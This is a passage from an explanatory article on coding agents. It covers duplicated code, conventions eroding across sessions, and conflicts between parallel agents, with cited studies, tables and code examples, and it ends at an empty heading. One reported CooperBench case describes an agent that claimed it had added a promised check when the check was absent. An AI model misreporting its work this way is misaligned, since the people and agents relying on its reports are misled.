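Tools that compare text can find the first three types, but Type 4 is much harder. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, expected agents to produce mostly Type 4, since they write code afresh where people often copy and paste. They examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. A model called CodeSage-Large turned each function into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that functions with similar purposes have similar vectors. The score of a pull request was the closest match between any new function `f` and any function `g`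 already in the project:

```
score = max over f, g of cos(v(f), v(g))
```

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A refactoring detector excluded functions that had only been moved or renamed. The average score was 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for human ones.

This does not mean that agents duplicated twice as much code. The score does not correct for the number of new functions in a pull request, so one with ten new functions has ten chances of a close match. The data also come from a single project, and there is no cutoff score for counting two functions as duplicates. The study suggests that agents duplicate more code than people do, but it does not show how much more.

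Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on people's review comments, this time across 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests showed more joy and sadness than comments on human ones, and less anger, disgust, fear and surprise. They suggest that agents' code looks so plausible that reviewers relax and don't check for duplicates. They did not test this, for example by comparing comments on pull requests with and without duplicated code.

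Reviewers may show little anger or surprise at agents' code simply because more of their comments are commands, which people have little reason to put emotion into. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with 2% on humans' pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 12% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human code. The extra rounds make it unlikely that reviewers are relaxed about agents' code, although many agents' pull requests get no review at all.

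Reviewers catch some of the duplication. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% referred to existing code outside the proposed change. One comment read, in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function." Such comments were more common in larger projects, on both agents' and people's pull requests. The study can't show how many duplicates the reviewers missed.

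### One change, two date functions

Duplicated code is a problem for consistency because a later change may reach only one of the copies. Suppose one session wrote `formatDate` for the orders page, and another wrote `invoiceDay` for the invoices page:

```js
function formatDate(d) {
  const month = String(d.getMonth() + 1).padStart(2, "0");
  const day = String(d.getDate()).padStart(2, "0");
  return `${d.getFullYear()}-${month}-${day}`;
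}

function invoiceDay(d) {
  const local = new Date(d.getTime() - d.getTimezoneOffset() * 60000);
  return local.toISOString().slice(0, 10);
}
```

Both return `2026-12-05` in the viewer's time zone but share almost no code, which makes them Type 4 clones. Suppose the company then decides that customers should see "5 Dec 2026". A developer finds `formatDate`, changes it and checks every page that calls it. The invoices page doesn't call it, so that page still shows `2026-12-05`, and its test still passes because it checks for the old format.

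If someone fixes a bug in only one copy of the code, the other copy stays broken. *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2009) looked for this in five systems that people had written. About half of the 1,427 groups of clones contained differences between the copies. The systems' developers judged the differences to be unintentional in 28% of those differing groups, and judged about half of the unintentional ones to be faults. Of these 107 faults, 17 could crash the program or lose data. In one, somebody had added a check for a missing value to one copy but not to the other.

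The risk depends on whether people know about the copies. In the oldest of the five systems, where the maintainers routinely searched for duplicates, only 10% of the differing groups differed unintentionally. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) found that developers of three Java systems had changed most of the Type 3 clones at the same time, possibly because they knew about them. An agent in a new session doesn't know about the copies. It would have to find `invoiceDay` with the same kind of search that missed `formatDate` in an earlier session.

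### Copies worth keeping

Some duplication is reasonable, because two functions can return the same text for different reasons. Suppose `invoiceDay` also fills in a file for an accounting program that accepts only dates like `2026-12-05`. If the invoices page had called `formatDate` instead, the accounting program would have rejected the file after the change to "5 Dec 2026". A change made to a shared function for one caller affects all of them.

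Programmers also warn against premature abstraction, merging similar code before it is clear what the cases have in common. The shared function then needs a setting for every exception, such as `formatDate(d, {short: true, utc: false, forExport: true})`, and becomes harder to understand than separate copies. A common rule of thumb is to wait for the third copy before merging.

Agents could make waiting less work later, since they can also do the merging. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a programmer, Steinberger, who spends about 20% of the time on such cleanup and has agents do all of it, partly with a duplicate finder called jscpd. But jscpd looks for repeated text and would not match the two date functions. Agents also seem to do such cleanup rarely. In *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), removing duplication was the main purpose of 1.1% of the commits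 (saved changes) in which agents set out to restructure code, compared with 13.7% in an earlier study of human developers. A language model assigned the purposes, and it labeled more than half of the agents' commits as maintainability, a broad category that may include some removal of duplicates.

To tell a justified copy from an accidental one, a team needs to know whether a change to the original should also apply to the copy. The project's history helps if people have repeatedly made the same edit to both. It helps less when the two have grown apart, because a forgotten fix looks the same as a deliberate difference, so Juergens and colleagues asked the developers which it was. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues separated justified copies from accidental ones, so their figures include an unknown number of copies worth keeping.

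For code that an agent wrote, the session's transcript can partly replace the developer's memory. It shows whether the agent opened `formatDate` before writing `invoiceDay`, and whether it gave a reason for not using it. If the agent never opened the function, the copy was an accident, even if it later turns out to be useful. If the agent gave a reason, a maintainer can check it, and a comment in the code would keep it for the next session:

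```js
// Keep this format: the accounting program rejects any other.
```

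## How inconsistency grows across sessions and across agents

An agent's choices outlast its session because later agents read its code and can copy any inconsistencies in it. Agents working at the same time can't see each other's unfinished code, so they can make incompatible choices even when the existing code is consistent.

### How a mixed folder changes

Suppose a folder contains three endpoints, two of which follow the team's convention, and that this convention is not the version agents write by default. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents in this position followed the convention in 49% of runs. After an agent adds a fourth endpoint, the expected share of files that follow the convention is:

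```
(2 + 0.49) / 4 = 0.62
```

When two of the three files in a folder follow the convention and an agent adds a fourth, the expected share of files that follow it falls from 67% to about 62%. Any one folder will end up at either 75% or 50%, and 62% is the average over many such folders. If all three files follow the convention, the next agent follows it 96% of the time, and the expected share is about 99%.

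The outcome is different for a team whose convention is also the agents' default. Each choice had only two versions, so we can turn the same rates round to cover that case:

| Files that follow the convention | Share before | Expected share after, if agents have a different default | Expected share after, if the convention is their default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 62% | 70% |
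| 1 of 3 | 33% | 30% | 38% |

In both columns, folders with mixed conventions move towards the agents' default. A team with an unusual convention can expect a smaller share of files to follow it as agents add new ones, while a convention that matches the default slowly becomes more common.

The calculation is only an illustration. Its rates pool six choices and four agents, and the results varied widely among them. For one choice, agents almost never adopted the convention when two out of three files followed it, which would lower the share to 50%. For another, the two GPT models nearly always adopted it under the same condition, which would raise the share to 73%. The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects the older files and that the task includes an instruction to follow existing conventions, as it did in the experiment. It can't be extended to a fifth file because Zhu and colleagues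 never tested a folder with four.

Their agents also started from a fresh copy of the project each time, so none inherited another agent's work. Code did accumulate in the five-task chains of Ma and colleagues, and rewritten functions became more common as the chains progressed. The SlopCodeBench benchmark tests the same process over longer sequences, with fewer restrictions on how the agent organises its code.

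### Agents extending their own programs

Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison leads SlopCodeBench, a benchmark that first appeared in early 2026. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, according to *SlopCode Bench*, a page from Snorkel AI, one of its funders. At each checkpoint, the agent starts a new session with its existing files and has to add to its own program to meet an extended specification. In the first three checkpoints of one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text, adds support for JavaScript and C++, and then adds search patterns with placeholders for pieces of code.

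The specifications cover only what a user of the program would see, so the agent decides how to organise the code and has to build on that decision later. It never sees the tests. Orlanski's team scores the code itself on two measures, erosion and verbosity:

```
mass(f)   = complexity(f) × √lines(f)
erosion   = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
verbosity = lines that are wasteful or duplicated / all lines
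```

A function's complexity is one plus the number of places where it can branch, such as an `if` or a loop. Erosion is the share of a program's total complexity contained in its most complex functions. For verbosity, one tool searches for about 200 wasteful patterns, such as nested `if` statements that the agent could have combined, and another searches for duplicated lines.

Take an invented program of 150 lines:

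| Function | Lines | Complexity | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | 100 | 20 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| `load` | 25 | 6 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| `save` | 25 | 4 | 4 × 5 = 20 |

Only `main` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 200 / 250, or 0.80. If 24 lines match a wasteful pattern, 12 are duplicates and 6 are both, then 30 different lines count towards verbosity, which is 30 / 150, or 0.20.

Orlanski's team tested 15 agents, using models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 increased from 3.6 to 23.7. The share of duplicated code almost doubled, while the number of wasteful patterns per line barely changed, so the growth in verbosity came mostly from duplication.

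One program by Opus 4.7 shows how this happens. At the first checkpoint, its `main` function had 38 lines and used a standard Python library to read the options that a user types after a command. By the eighth it had 240 lines, and the agent had replaced the library with a loop that handled each option by hand. Users can type an option in two ways, so the loop had a pair of branches like this one for each of seven options:

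```python
if word == "--role":
    role = words[i + 1]
elif word.startswith("--role="):
    role = word.split("=", 1)[1]
```

The agent never moved the repeated logic into a function, so anyone who wants to change how the program reads options has to edit all seven pairs.

Neither measure detects broken conventions directly, though duplicated lines are the closest indicator. The 40 delete controls could have four colours and four ways of confirming, and still score well on both measures if each function is short and worded differently. Whether such code makes the agents that inherit it perform worse is a separate question. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) attributes most of the drop in performance to inherited test failures.

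### Human projects on the same measures

Orlanski's team applied both measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, at up to 30 points in each repository's history, to see whether code written by people declines in the same way.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
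| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Human projects got worse too, and verbosity rose in nearly as many of them. The main difference is how fast they got worse, which is hard to compare because the steps being measured are different. An agent's step adds a whole new set of features to a small, young program, while a human repository's step is the gap between two sampled commits, which may contain a large feature or a one-line fix. A fairer comparison would measure the rise per thousand lines of new code, or give people the same 36 problems.

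The verbosity score also penalises deliberate copies. Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular library of AI models, scores 0.451, slightly worse than the average agent. Much of its duplication comes from having a separate implementation for each family of models.

The repositories also give some evidence of how real projects have changed since AI assistance became common. For 321 of them, Orlanski's team had at least three samples each from before and after January 2024. Erosion was higher in the later period in 59% of these repositories and verbosity was higher in 55%, but the typical increases were small (0.014 for erosion and 0.002 for verbosity). An agent adds about twice as much erosion in one checkpoint.

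These figures can't isolate the effect of agents. The team did not record which projects used them, and large projects tend to become more complex as they age anyway. The dividing date also comes well before agents wrote much of anyone's code. A modest effect across all projects could hide a large one in the few that relied heavily on agents.

### Instructions, reminders and newer models

Prompting agents to write better code improved its quality but mostly did not stop the decline. Orlanski's team tried two alternative prompts with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as overlong functions and unnecessary checks, and the other told the agent to plan before writing. The list of bad habits lowered average verbosity by 28% to 36% and average erosion by 34% to 58%. (The team reports "up to a third" for both in its summary, which is too low for erosion.) Quality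 started higher but usually fell about as fast as before. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the list of bad habits, which produced better code at the last checkpoint than at the first.

The prompts raised the cost of each checkpoint by about 12%. The share of checkpoints at which the agent's program passed every test so far also fell, by 2.4 percentage points with one prompt and 3.6 with the other. These are large drops, given that the best agent's share was only 14.8%.

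Snorkel AI has since published scores for newer models. These are some of them, with the human average for comparison:

| Model and reasoning effort | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 0.70 | 0.23 |
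| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Human repositories | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Verbosity has clearly improved, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting in the table is below the human average. But Astra scores worse on erosion than GPT-5.5 did, and every model in the table is well above the human figure for erosion. More reasoning lowers both scores, but for Opus 5.5 it also raises the cost per checkpoint from $0.99 to $4.17. The scores are averages over all checkpoints, so they don't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

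*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) followed newer models through the checkpoints on 35 of the problems, using GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3. Whenever an agent changed code, the harness sent it a list of the changed functions with a complexity above 6, along with general advice on simplifying them. With this feedback, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models.

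Some of the reduction in erosion came from the advice rather than the measurements. A comparison group that received only the advice, after every change, finished with erosion between 0.046 for Haiku and 0.696 for Luna, which was 0.13 to 0.38 lower than with no messages. For Haiku, the advice accounted for most of the reduction. Repeating the advice during a session may therefore matter more than giving it once at the start, but the two studies used different models and wording, so they don't test this directly.

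The agents also lowered their scores partly by splitting long functions, which reduces measured erosion even if the program is no simpler. For three of the models, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every piece called from only one place had been merged back into its caller, and between 8% and 18% of the reduction remained. The same models' programs did have 14% to 21% fewer branches overall, so some of the simplification was real. The feedback had no detectable effect on any model's test results, but the data don't rule out a small decline.

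So the decline in SlopCodeBench is not inevitable when agents build on their own work. Pressure during the session can reduce it, at least for a property that a program can easily measure. No comparable measure exists for whether a new delete button looks like the others.

### Agents working at the same time

An agent in a later session can at least read the work from earlier ones. Agents that start together each get the same copy of the project and can't see each other's changes until someone merges them. Git, which most projects use for merging, automatically combines changes to different lines and reports a conflict for someone to resolve when changes affect the same lines.

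Many incompatible changes affect different lines. This example follows a test in Muku's *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026):

```js
// One agent changes how the program stores an invoice
{ amountCents: 1250 }        // was { amount: 12.50 }

// Another agent, in another file, adds up the invoices
total += invoice.amount      // this field no longer exists
```

Git merges these changes without a warning. Each agent's tests passed before the merge because the agent ran them on a version of the project in which its code was correct.

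*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often parallel work fails. Each of its 652 tasks, written for 12 open-source libraries, consists of two features that can coexist but involve overlapping code. Either a single agent built both features, or two agents built one each in separate copies of the project and could message each other. The merged code had to pass the tests for both features. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. In a test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

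Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages to each other, which reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. Pairs that began with a message about their plans had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for the rest. Khatua and colleagues explain why fewer conflicts did not lead to more success by distinguishing agreement about where to edit from agreement about what to build. In one case, two agents carefully divided up the lines of a file but never discussed the values their code would pass to each other, and the merged program failed.

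Agents often failed to coordinate even after a clear message. The researchers read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to an agent that had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. Another 32% involved agents not doing what they had promised. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had no way to find out because it could not see the other agent's copy of the code.

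Those models are now more than a year old, but newer ones show the same weakness. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested pairs of agents that did not know about each other, as might happen when two programmers each give a task to their own agent. The 155 tasks were of two types. In complementary tasks, the agents have to agree on how their parts connect, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. In contradictory tasks, both have to change the same code. For example, one agent might be asked to make sorting ignore capitalization and the other to allow sorting in reverse. A single line of code can do both, but an agent that knows of only one request will probably write a line that handles only that one.

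| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Complementary tasks | Contradictory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |

Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and letting them communicate recovered only a small part of the loss. They usually discussed the right subjects but read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't build it. When the agents took turns instead, so that the second could read the first one's code, they succeeded about half the time, which suggests that seeing another agent's finished work helps more than hearing what it intends to do.

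Both benchmarks overstate how often parallel agents clash in ordinary work, because their designers chose tasks that would clash. Two agents that work on distant parts of a project may never affect each other. But the benchmarks also miss some clashes, because their tests only detect those that break something. If ten agents each add a delete button in a different shade of red, every test passes and the changes merge without conflicts.

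How much parallel agents diverge on such harmless-looking choices probably depends on how strong their defaults are. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents with no code to copy almost always picked the same version, so parallel agents might agree on the format of an identification number without coordinating. For a shade of red, where the default is likely to be weak, each agent would make its own choice. After the merge, the next session would start with ten conflicting precedents, which leads to the mixed-folder problem.

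### One agent, two repositories

A single agent can also fail to make two parts of its own work fit together, so isolation does not explain every mismatch. In *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 171 real changes that each involved at least two repositories, and gave each change to one agent that could edit all the repositories involved. They kept only tasks in which the tests failed unless every repository changed. In one task, a login service was combining several cookies (small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser) into one line of its reply. To fix this, the service had to keep the cookies in a list, and a second program in another repository had to send them separately.

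The best of the five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 58% of the tasks. The most common cause of failure was inconsistency between the repositories, such as code in one repository sending data in a format that code in another did not expect. Such inconsistency accounted for 44% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures and between 29% and 41% of failures for the three other models with published figures.

That share is high partly because every task depended on a connection between repositories. A second experiment gives a better idea of the extra difficulty. The researchers split the two-repository tasks so that the agent had to change only one side. The success rate rose to 65% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 53% to 62% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Having to keep two repositories consistent thus lowered success rates by 6 to 9 percentage points, much less than the drop for Opus 4.8 when two agents split the work. The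 benchmarks use different tasks and models, so the gap is only suggestive, but it would make sense, because an agent that can open both sides of a connection has a chance to compare them.

### Plans and decision records

One response to these results is that the agents lacked a plan, and that human programmers would also clash if nobody divided the work among them. Several systems now divide the work before it begins, including two described in *Claim Plane* (2026). In CAID, a central agent assigns tasks based on which parts of the code depend on each other. Co-Coder divides the project to minimize dependencies between agents, and its developers report better accuracy, cost and speed when those dependencies are sparse.

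Muku built such a planner, called Nerveplane. It takes a list of the files each task will change, assigns agents separate files, and merges a change to a shared format before the code that relies on it. In the invoice test, the planner also gave the second agent the exact new format. With Claude Opus 4.8, all 15 attempts using the plan produced a working program, compared with none of 15 without coordination. A vague warning that a teammate might be editing a file also produced no successes. With the plan, GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five attempts and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five.

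This is strong evidence that an agent will use the right information if it gets it in time. It is weaker evidence for planning, because someone had already done the hard part by working out that the format would change and which task this would affect, and had listed the files by hand. The test also combined separate files, merge order and precise instructions, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Muku was testing his own tool on a handful of scenarios.

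Mediratta and colleagues doubt that central planning can work in large projects, where thousands of people may be making requests and no planner could gather them all before work starts. This objection is weaker for a small team, or for one developer who runs five agents and knows what each is doing. But even a good plan settles only the choices its author foresees. For example, dividing the files between agents prevents two of them from rewriting the same page, but they may still choose different button colours for their separate pages.

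A decision record can deal with some of the rest. It is a short note of what a team has decided and why, kept where later agents will find it. One for the delete controls might read:

```
Deleting records
Decision:  red button, labelled "Delete", with a confirmation box.
Exception: comments disappear at once and offer "Undo".
Reason:    users deleted invoices by accident.
```

Nerveplane stores such decisions separately from the agents' conversations. Muku tested whether an agent would repeat a mistake that an earlier session had ruled out. Agents using either Claude model repeated it every time unless they had the record of that decision, in which case they never did. The stronger model benefited as much as the weaker one, since neither could have guessed a decision it had not seen. This was also a small pilot, but its results are consistent with the larger experiment by Zhu and colleagues,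 in which agents almost always followed a written rule when it conflicted with the existing code.

When sessions run one after another, a written record also gives later agents information that isn't in the code. An agent that finds four kinds of delete control can learn from the record that the one on the comments page is deliberate and the other differences are mistakes. Agents that work in parallel benefit only from records of decisions made before they start. If two of them face the same new question at the same time, each may record a sensible but different answer, leaving the project with two written conventions.

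## Which inconsistencies cause harm

The size of an inconsistency is a poor guide to the harm it does. By default, the Python testing tool pytest runs only functions whose names start with `test`. If an agent names a test `check_invoice_total`, pytest never runs it and gives no error message. Using `invTotal` in one file and `invoice_total` in another is also a naming inconsistency, but it doesn't change how the program runs. The table below therefore ranks inconsistencies by their consequences, from least to most serious.

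| Consequence | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The code looks uneven | Some files have optional brackets and others don't | People reading the code, slightly |
| Later changes take longer or miss a place | A developer updates one of two date functions | The next developer or agent |
| Users see a difference | Orders ask for confirmation, but invoices disappear at once | Users |
| The program does something wrong or unsafe | One page skips a check that all the others make | Users and the project's owner |

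This order has exceptions. If every page but one asks for confirmation before deleting, a user may delete an invoice by mistake on that page, and this can do more damage than a crash on a page that hardly anyone visits. Some visible inconsistencies do little harm, since few users will notice three slightly different reds. Most research on coding agents has measured code and tests, so there is little evidence on how often inconsistent pages confuse users.

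### A step missing on one path

Serious inconsistencies often arise when several parts of a program need the same step and an agent adds a new part without it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, describe a case in Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. Malformed text sometimes contains surrogates, special codes that some systems use in pairs to represent one character, such as an emoji. The part of Tiktoken that does the splitting is written in the language Rust and can't accept them. The library's main function therefore catches the error, repairs the text and tries again. In simplified form:

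```python
try:
    return rust_encode(text)
except UnicodeEncodeError:
    repaired = text.encode("utf-16", "surrogatepass").decode("utf-16", "replace")
    return rust_encode(repaired)
```

The repair joins matching surrogates into the character they represent and replaces stray ones with the symbol "�". A comment in the source code explains why the repair is there.

An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add an option for encoding text in overlapping chunks. The task description told it to keep the recovery for text that the library doesn't divide into chunks, and it did. But the new code for chunks called the Rust part directly:

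```python
for chunk in chunks:
    result.append(rust_encode(chunk))   # no recovery
```

All 18 functional checks passed because none of them sent malformed text through the new code. A separate check that He and colleagues wrote for this convention failed. Anyone who turned on chunking could get an error for text that the library otherwise accepts.

Copying the recovery into the loop would still have lost an emoji whenever a chunk boundary fell between its two surrogates, because each half would have turned into a "�". The agent should have repaired the text before splitting it, but to work that out it would have needed to understand what the recovery was for.

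Agents seem to break conventions of this kind much less often than harmless ones. In a study by He and colleagues, agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 121 tasks in six Python libraries. Without extra guidance, they met an average of 88% to 96% of the applicable conventions on how the program behaves, such as error recovery and compatibility, but 25% to 34% of those on tests, documentation, style and similar contribution requirements. In one case, an agent added an option to Jinja, a library for filling in web-page templates, and passed all 171 functional checks but left out the required entry in the list of changes. A maintainer can add that entry in a minute, while the Tiktoken omission might go unnoticed until a user's program crashes.

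A missing security check can have the same form as the Tiktoken omission. Suppose the application with 40 delete controls contains these two functions:

```python
@app.delete("/orders/<id>")
def delete_order(id):
    require_permission("delete")
    database.delete("orders", id)
    return "", 204

@app.delete("/invoices/<id>")
def delete_invoice(id):
    database.delete("invoices", id)
    return "", 204
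```

If an agent writes two delete endpoints and leaves the permission check out of the one for invoices, a test that logs in as an administrator and deletes a record will pass for both. But anyone who sends the right request can delete an invoice, even if the page hides the button from them. Catching this requires a test that tries to delete an invoice without permission.

This example is invented, but agents do drop and weaken checks in real code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared developers' functions with agents' versions of them. In one case, the developers' function rejected a call with two lists, while the agent's accepted it. In another, the developers' function for managing a cluster of servers stopped when a step failed, while the agent's printed certain errors and continued. Neither is a documented security flaw, but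 they show that an agent's code can pass a project's existing tests with a check missing. The comparison doesn't show how often agents leave out permission checks.

### Whether later agents do worse on agents' code

Patel and colleagues made these comparisons in an experiment called CodeThread, which tests whether agents have more trouble building on agents' code than on human code. They started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, most of which involve fixing a bug or adding a feature in an existing project. For each task, they emptied some of the project's functions and had an agent write them again. They kept only the versions that passed the existing tests and didn't already solve the task. An agent running the same model then attempted the task twice, once with the agent's functions and once with the original human ones.

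The table shows how much the success rate changed, in percentage points, when the agent built on agent-written code instead of human-written code. It covers the tasks that all four models could attempt.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
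| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The success rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Many of the differences are tiny, since a single task is worth 3.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 6.2 points on FeatBench. SWE-bench Pro is larger and gives better evidence, with clear drops for three of the four models. Each agent made only one attempt per version, so some differences are due to chance. But across the whole experiment, only one version led to success in 454 cases, and in 64% of them it was the human code. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that split.

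When the agent's functions contained a change to input checks or error handling, the odds that the human version was the successful one were 1.83 times as high. The usual measures of maintainability, such as the length and complexity of the rewritten functions, didn't predict which version would succeed. The statistical model explained only a small part of the variation. A language model then examined 262 failures that followed a difference between the agent's functions and the human ones, and traced only 54 to that difference, so most of the disadvantage is still unexplained.

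*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* reaches a more favourable conclusion about agents' code. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems attempted the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with the system's own. The researchers ran each system with GPT-5.6 Luna and with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and used hidden tests to check both the new task and the earlier ones.

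On the new task alone, the systems' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes. The gap was wider when all the earlier tests also had to pass:

| State of the system's own earlier code | Pairs of attempts | Success from developers' code | Success from its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
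| Passed every earlier test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 1.9% figure is low partly by definition, because an attempt counts as a failure if it leaves an old fault in place. But old faults also made new tasks harder. In one project, an agent had to make a program read a list of code changes from text. The agent split the text into lines and lost the line endings, which broke the feature. When a later task needed similar code, the agent reused its faulty version and failed again.

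When the earlier tests passed, the systems did about as well on their own code as on the developers'. The researchers therefore advise teams to keep those tests passing and say that teams don't need to review agents' code for style or structural drift to protect later maintenance, but this advice goes further than the evidence. On the new task alone, the difference in these cases was −1.4 points (95% confidence interval −4.0 to +1.1), so a moderate disadvantage from building on their own code is still possible. The average drop for bug fixes in CodeThread was 4.05 points, only just outside that range.

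The sequences were also short, and half the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python. Three small changes could not produce forty inconsistent delete controls, and the tests would probably have missed them anyway.

Code that passes the earlier tests can still cause failures later, as one of the project's examples shows. An agent had to make a program for reading schedules work under Python 3, where a command called `xrange` no longer exists. The developers had defined a replacement once for the whole file, but the agent corrected only the function that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history relied on the shared definition, so 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version. In a live project, the person writing that later code would probably have noticed the missing definition immediately, but would still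 have had to fix it in more places.

In both SWE-Maintain and CodeThread, neither complexity nor the size of the earlier change predicted when an agent's code would hinder the next task, though SWE-Maintain had only 36 such cases to analyse. Rising complexity scores like those in SlopCodeBench are thus weak evidence that later agents will fail. A change in the code's behaviour is a clearer warning sign, whether the existing tests catch it, as they often did in SWE-Maintain, or miss it, as in CodeThread. SWE-Maintain hid the tests for earlier work, but agents in a real project can usually run them, so inherited failures may do less harm in practice.

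### What human maintainers correct and reject

Agents' success rates don't measure how much work inconsistent code creates for reviewers. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* is an early study that compares 567 pull requests developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with a matched set of 567 human pull requests by the same developers in the same projects.

| | With Claude Code | Human |
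|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Median time until acceptance | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Accepted after further changes | 45.1% | 41.5% |

Only the difference in acceptance was statistically significant. Of the 214 accepted pull requests that needed further changes, 48% had bugs fixed, 29% had documentation updated, 27% had code restructured and 23% had style corrected. Some needed several kinds of change. Style corrections affected about one in ten of all accepted pull requests. The researchers didn't classify the changes to human pull requests, so we can't tell whether agents needed more style corrections than people did.

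Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 717 pull requests from five agents, including Codex and Devin. Of the 353 rejected ones, 36% had clearly failed, for example by breaking tests. Another 31% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating someone else's work, and the rest had no visible reason for rejection. Reviewers prompted or made changes in 15% of the 364 accepted pull requests. These changes commonly dealt with missing tests, settings for automated checks, or project conventions, and less often with the code's main function.

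Acceptance is weak evidence that code follows a project's conventions, because someone may accept it without looking closely. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites earlier findings that most AI-generated pull requests get no human review and that acceptance is a weak indicator of the code's later quality. In an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann, summarised by Farrag, people who did comment on agents' pull requests most often discussed whether the code worked, followed by restructuring, documentation and style.

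More recently, some maintainers have begun to label unwanted contributions as "AI slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories and found 1,786 pull requests with such a label or title, up to July 2026. The number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. These pull requests came from only 76 repositories, and two of those accounted for about 42% of them. The maintainers' reasons included:

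| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's policy on AI | 141 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Had no apparent value | 92 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 |
| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 |

Coding style is only part of the 88, which also include missing descriptions and badly written commit messages. Maintainers seem to reject these contributions mainly because they are unwanted, pointless or wrong. They closed half of the rejected ones within about six and a half hours. That figure and the merge times from 2025 measure how long pull requests waited, not how long anyone spent reading them, so it is still unknown how many extra hours reviewers work because of inconsistency.

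### Which conventions are worth enforcing

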